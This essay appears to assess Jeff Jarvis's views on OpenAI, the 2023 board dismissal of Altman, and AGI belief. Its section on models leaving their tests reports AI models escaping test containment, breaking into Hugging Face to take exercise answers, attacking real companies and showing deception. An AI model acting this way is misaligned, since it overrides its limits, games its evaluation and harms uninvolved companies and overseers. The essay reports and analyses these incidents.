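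There is also good evidence that beliefs about AI raised the stakes for the directors. Hagey told Jarvis that effective altruism "itself was not a driving force", but described the directors watching GPT-4 pass an advanced school biology test before OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Hagey thought this had persuaded them that AGI might arrive sooner than expected and that the board needed to work well. They were then less willing to accept what they felt were lies from Altman. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes were "going to get a lot higher". The New Yorker reported that Sutskever had concluded that Altman's conduct did not create an environment "conducive to the creation of a safe AGI".

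It is harder to show that these beliefs came from effective altruism. Sutskever held them without any known role in the movement, and safe AGI was OpenAI's official mission. The movement probably influenced how Toner and McCauley thought about AI, but the GPT-4 demonstration could have alarmed a director who had never heard of effective altruism.

The evidence that effective altruist beliefs caused the dismissal is weak. People who suspect an ideological motive can point to the board's talks about merging with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that other directors were much more supportive of a merger than he was, and that Toner had suggested it. Toner publicly denied both claims, according to Marketing AI Institute. Either way, the talks came after the firing, when the directors had practical reasons to look for help, so they are weak evidence of why the board voted as it did.

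The vote is better evidence. Altman's opponents had four votes out of six, a bare majority, so they needed Sutskever and D'Angelo as well as Toner and McCauley. Neither Sutskever nor D'Angelo is known to have belonged to the movement, so a director evidently did not have to be an effective altruist to want Altman gone. But Toner and McCauley might have given him another chance if they had been less worried about AI.

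## Was OpenAI united by one belief about AI?

Most of the people who fought over OpenAI's direction believed AGI was coming, so Jarvis is right that they shared something like a creed. But they disagreed about what AGI was and how to prepare for it, and those disagreements affected how OpenAI tested and released its products. Jarvis is less convincing when he associates their idea of safety with the distant future, because by the summer of 2026 AI models were breaking out of tests and into real companies' computers.

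### A company of believers

In "Demote the doomsters" Jarvis had written that everyone at OpenAI seemed to be in the same cult. He said something similar on *How to Dodge Techno and Moral Panics*, a podcast from the online-safety organisation ConnectSafely. The host, Larry Magid, asked why Altman had signed a statement comparing AI to nuclear war, and wondered whether he wanted to discourage competition. Jarvis pointed to TESCREAL, which he called "faux philosophies that motivate folks like Altman, Musk and others". Elsewhere he has said such warnings are a way to win investors and favourable laws. Altman could have both motives, but the more sincerely he believes in the danger, the less sense it makes to call his warnings a sales pitch.

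Keach Hagey gave some of the best evidence that people at OpenAI shared one belief about AI. She told Jarvis and his co-hosts that, in OpenAI's early years, one of the first questions in any job interview was whether the candidate believed in AGI. Some people with impressive CVs didn't quite believe, but after a few months among colleagues who did, "you get the religion", according to TWiT's transcript. Her account suggests that OpenAI had few doubters, but it doesn't show that the belief was unfounded, because a company founded to build AGI would naturally prefer people who thought it possible.

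Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, a critical history of OpenAI, found that the believers struggled to explain themselves. She spent three days at the company in 2019 for MIT Technology Review, and she described the visit to Jarvis and his co-hosts in September 2025. According to TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 835 Transcript* (2025), she asked Greg Brockman why OpenAI was spending billions of dollars to build AGI. She wasn't sure he had answered, so she asked him to put it another way. Brockman paused for about ten seconds, until Sutskever offered to take the question. Hao thought OpenAI's leaders were used to defending their work only to people in AI and technology, with whom they had "some kind of shared worldview or lingo". Jarvis thought they "really were confused about what they were doing together".

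Jarvis asked Hao whether people at OpenAI at least agreed on a definition of AGI. She said most would call it human-level intelligence in a machine. But scientists have no agreed way to measure human intelligence, so she considered the definition meaningless. People at OpenAI did not see the vagueness as a problem. Hao agreed when Jarvis suggested that AGI was a vessel for people's own views.

Hao's answer supports Jarvis less than it seems to, because people who use "AGI" to mean different things do not share one belief. Hao said this was why OpenAI had so much infighting. Ideological camps formed around different ideas of what AGI would be and what it would do to the world, and each tried to steer the company its own way. Jarvis could reply that religions have schisms too, but he would then have to take the divisions within OpenAI seriously.

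Jarvis did call a different belief "religion" later in the interview. Laporte, playing devil's advocate, said Sutskever and others thought they had found the philosopher's stone: they would reach superintelligence if they kept enlarging transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, and any other path was a dead end. "It's religion, then," said Jarvis. Hao thought OpenAI should have explored other approaches, because researchers had known about the weaknesses of transformers from early on.

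Unlike most religious beliefs, though, this one leads to predictions that people can check within a few years. Hao gave as one example of weakness that chatbots still broke down on maths problems. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample that settled the Jacobian problem, a famous question in algebra, as Laporte mentioned in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 880 transcript* (2026). That result makes the bet on scale harder to dismiss as faith, though it doesn't prove AGI is coming.

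### Tribes, definitions and two resignations

Altman sometimes said OpenAI had three tribes: researchers, AI safety people and policy people. Hagey, who reported this, added a fourth, the start-up people. Many in the safety tribe were effective altruists or close to the movement, and she said a lot of them were "freaking out" about corners being cut. Some safety staff had left years earlier to found Anthropic, and others left after Altman's return. Hagey thought OpenAI had become unwelcoming to anyone who put safety first.

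The tribes did not even agree on what safety meant. In one of her first interviews with Altman, Hagey asked him to define AI safety. He said, in her paraphrase, that it meant a world better off with AI than it would have been without it. The answer startled her because Altman was talking a lot about existential risk at the time, and his definition sounded more like economics. By that definition, a product that badly hurt some people could count as safe if it helped others enough.

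Altman's definition is good evidence for Jarvis's complaint that people have mangled the word "safety". But it does little to show that safety at OpenAI meant science fiction, because a running total of benefits and harms would include everything on Jarvis's list, from biased outputs to fraud.

Jan Leike used the word very differently when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His Superalignment team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, and he thought it was neglecting security, monitoring and AI's effects on society as well as the control of superintelligence.

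Leike was certainly worried about machines smarter than people, and he saw them as a near-term problem. When OpenAI announced his team in July 2023, it gave them four years to solve it. Much of Leike's list would also make sense to someone who thought AGI was nonsense, because any software company needs security and monitoring.

Sutskever made no such complaint when he left. He said he would work on a project that was "very personally meaningful" to him, and a month later he announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence. His public statement is therefore not evidence that he resigned over safety, although he had voted to fire Altman six months earlier. Leike joined Anthropic, so both men kept working towards advanced AI.

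### Does a shared belief make the quarrels minor?

A quarrel about how to prepare for AGI can look like a dispute between theologians to someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy. Jarvis has a good point about the questions that OpenAI's factions rarely asked. Hao said OpenAI's founders wanted to get there first, "wherever that is", and she compared the AI industry's talk of competition to the language of old empires, in which humanity goes to heaven if the good empire wins and to hell if the evil one does. Her objections concern the land and energy that data centres use, the workers whose labour the companies exploit, and the companies' hold over research. A faction that wanted to build AGI more carefully could have won every argument inside OpenAI without addressing most of those problems.

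But people who believe AGI is coming can disagree about what to do. The belief can be a reason to hurry, to slow down or to stop, and one person can see merit in more than one of these. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, argued in September 2026 that the best reason to train much smarter models quickly was to defend against other AI. In the same passage, which Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, Pachocki wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes. That month OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which it thought might begin an "AGI era", according to the newsletter Last Week in AI. The belief in AGI and the disagreement over how to act on it had both outlasted the departures.

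The argument also had consequences for people who did not share the belief. OpenAI's factions were deciding how long to test a model, how much computing power to give safety research and whether anyone could stop a release. Customers, and companies whose computers the model might reach, have a stake in those decisions whatever AGI turns out to be.

### Models that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI tested an unreleased model on Exploit Gym, a set of hacking exercises. The company had left off the model's usual restrictions to see what it could do, and relied on keeping it away from the internet. The model found a previously unknown flaw in software on the local network and used it to get online. It then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took the answers to the exercises.

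Laporte said in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 881 transcript* (2026) that the attack involved more than 17,000 actions over several days. The model reached little customer data apart from the answers, but Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure.

Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude had attacked three real companies during tests and published malicious code on the internet. According to TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 882 transcript* (2026), the exercise's instructions said the models had no internet access, but Irregular, a testing partner, had left access on by mistake. By September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. Its report that month, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks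 recklessly, but it did not find that they had tried to hide their actions.

These incidents don't fit either kind of safety that Jarvis described to Hagey. They had real victims, so they were present harms, but they were also examples of a problem alignment researchers had studied for years, in which a system pursues the goal it was given in ways people never intended. The week it admitted responsibility, OpenAI wrote that it had seen powerful models try to leave their test environments during long tasks.

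OpenAI's decision to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra belongs in the same middle ground. Reuters reported that OpenAI made the decision in September 2026 because the model had fallen short in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. People can object to a product that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions without having a theory of superintelligence.

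None of this establishes that AI will cause human extinction. Nate B. Jones, an AI commentator who discussed the Hugging Face attack with Jarvis, pointed out that the model was trying to pass a test and had not picked a target of its own, such as a nuclear power plant. People had also made the attacks possible, by removing restrictions in one case and leaving a connection open in the other. To cause extinction, an AI would have to do harm on a vastly larger scale and keep doing it while people tried to stop it.

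*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how the incident changed the feelings of a writer who had doubted that extinction was plausible within a few years. A vivid example can change how someone feels without supplying any of the missing steps in the argument. Still, the attack was a reason to worry somewhat more, because a leading developer had relied on containment that failed.

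### Jarvis on the break-ins

Jarvis's first reaction, on 22 July, was that OpenAI "didn't confess, they bragged". Jones disagreed. He thought OpenAI was trying to make something that was not supposed to happen look as good as possible, and recalled that Anthropic had lost control of a launch after advertising how dangerous its own model was. A week later, Laporte quoted a Financial Times report that OpenAI's testing and security staff were unsurprised but "completely freaked out". Altman said on a podcast that the world was "now like in the singularity" and that he expected it to be hugely positive. Jarvis's charge of bragging fits Altman much better than the staff.

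Jarvis also joked, "You told me to make paperclips, I made paperclips." The joke accurately applied a thought experiment, a favourite of the people he calls doomsters, in which an AI with the harmless goal of making paperclips destroys everything else to make more of them. He then observed that guardrails had failed twice. OpenAI had not anticipated which ones it would need, and when Hugging Face asked American models to help analyse the attack, their guardrails blocked the request, so it had to use a Chinese model. This criticism of guardrails was sharper than the one in "Demote the doomsters" because he drew it from an actual failure.

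On 29 July he objected to calling the incident a hack. "Hack is an anthropomorphization," he said, because it implied that the model knew it was doing wrong. He may be right about what the model knew, but Hugging Face had to make the same repairs either way. Human misuse, his explanation in 2024, doesn't fully account for the incident either. OpenAI's staff were careless, but nobody had asked the model to break into another company.

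Jarvis's co-host, Paris Martineau, criticized OpenAI on grounds that don't depend on any view about AGI. In its safety framework, OpenAI had promised to halt development until suitable safeguards were in place if a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. Jones had said that OpenAI had paused internal use of the model, but Martineau saw no sign of a wider halt. Jarvis agreed.

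Jarvis was more dismissive of Anthropic's disclosure on 3 August. "I think Anthropic was jealous," he said, adding that somebody had just left a machine connected to the internet. That accurately describes how the models got out, but it does not explain why they carried on once there was evidence that the targets were real. Anthropic published a fuller report a month later, and Jarvis is not known to have commented on it or on GPT-6.1 Astra.

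Jarvis does take some of these dangers seriously. In April, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because of its skill at hacking, he worried that once a competitor caught up "there's no cyber security anymore", according to TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 865 transcript* (2026). In August he said of Tesla's self-driving software, "I can't believe that it's not regulated" (TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 884 transcript*). But he doesn't trust a few companies or officials to control AI in the name of safety. When Laporte suggested government should control a model like Mythos, Jarvis compared the idea to giving the Pope sole ownership of the printing press.

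He was equally suspicious of the calls to slow AI development that followed the break-ins, which CSIS's *Three More AI Hacking Incidents, and a Push to 'Pace the Frontier'* discussed. Jarvis accused the leading companies of trying to keep newcomers out, and thought they feared cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. His late-July BuzzMachine post, *AI Communism*, mocks an OpenAI strategist for warning that such models could lead to AI provided by the state. His suspicion is reasonable where a company would profit from the rules it proposes. But a danger can be real even if a company has a selfish reason to warn about it, and Hugging Face had already faced a real one by then.

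Jarvis raised two more practical objections to a bill in Congress that would create a kill switch for dangerous AI. Hugging Face had not known for days whose model was attacking it, so nobody would have known what to switch off. And no official can switch off a model that people run on their own machines. Both objections also weaken the reassurance he had taken from LeCun earlier in the year, that even intelligent machines can be unplugged.
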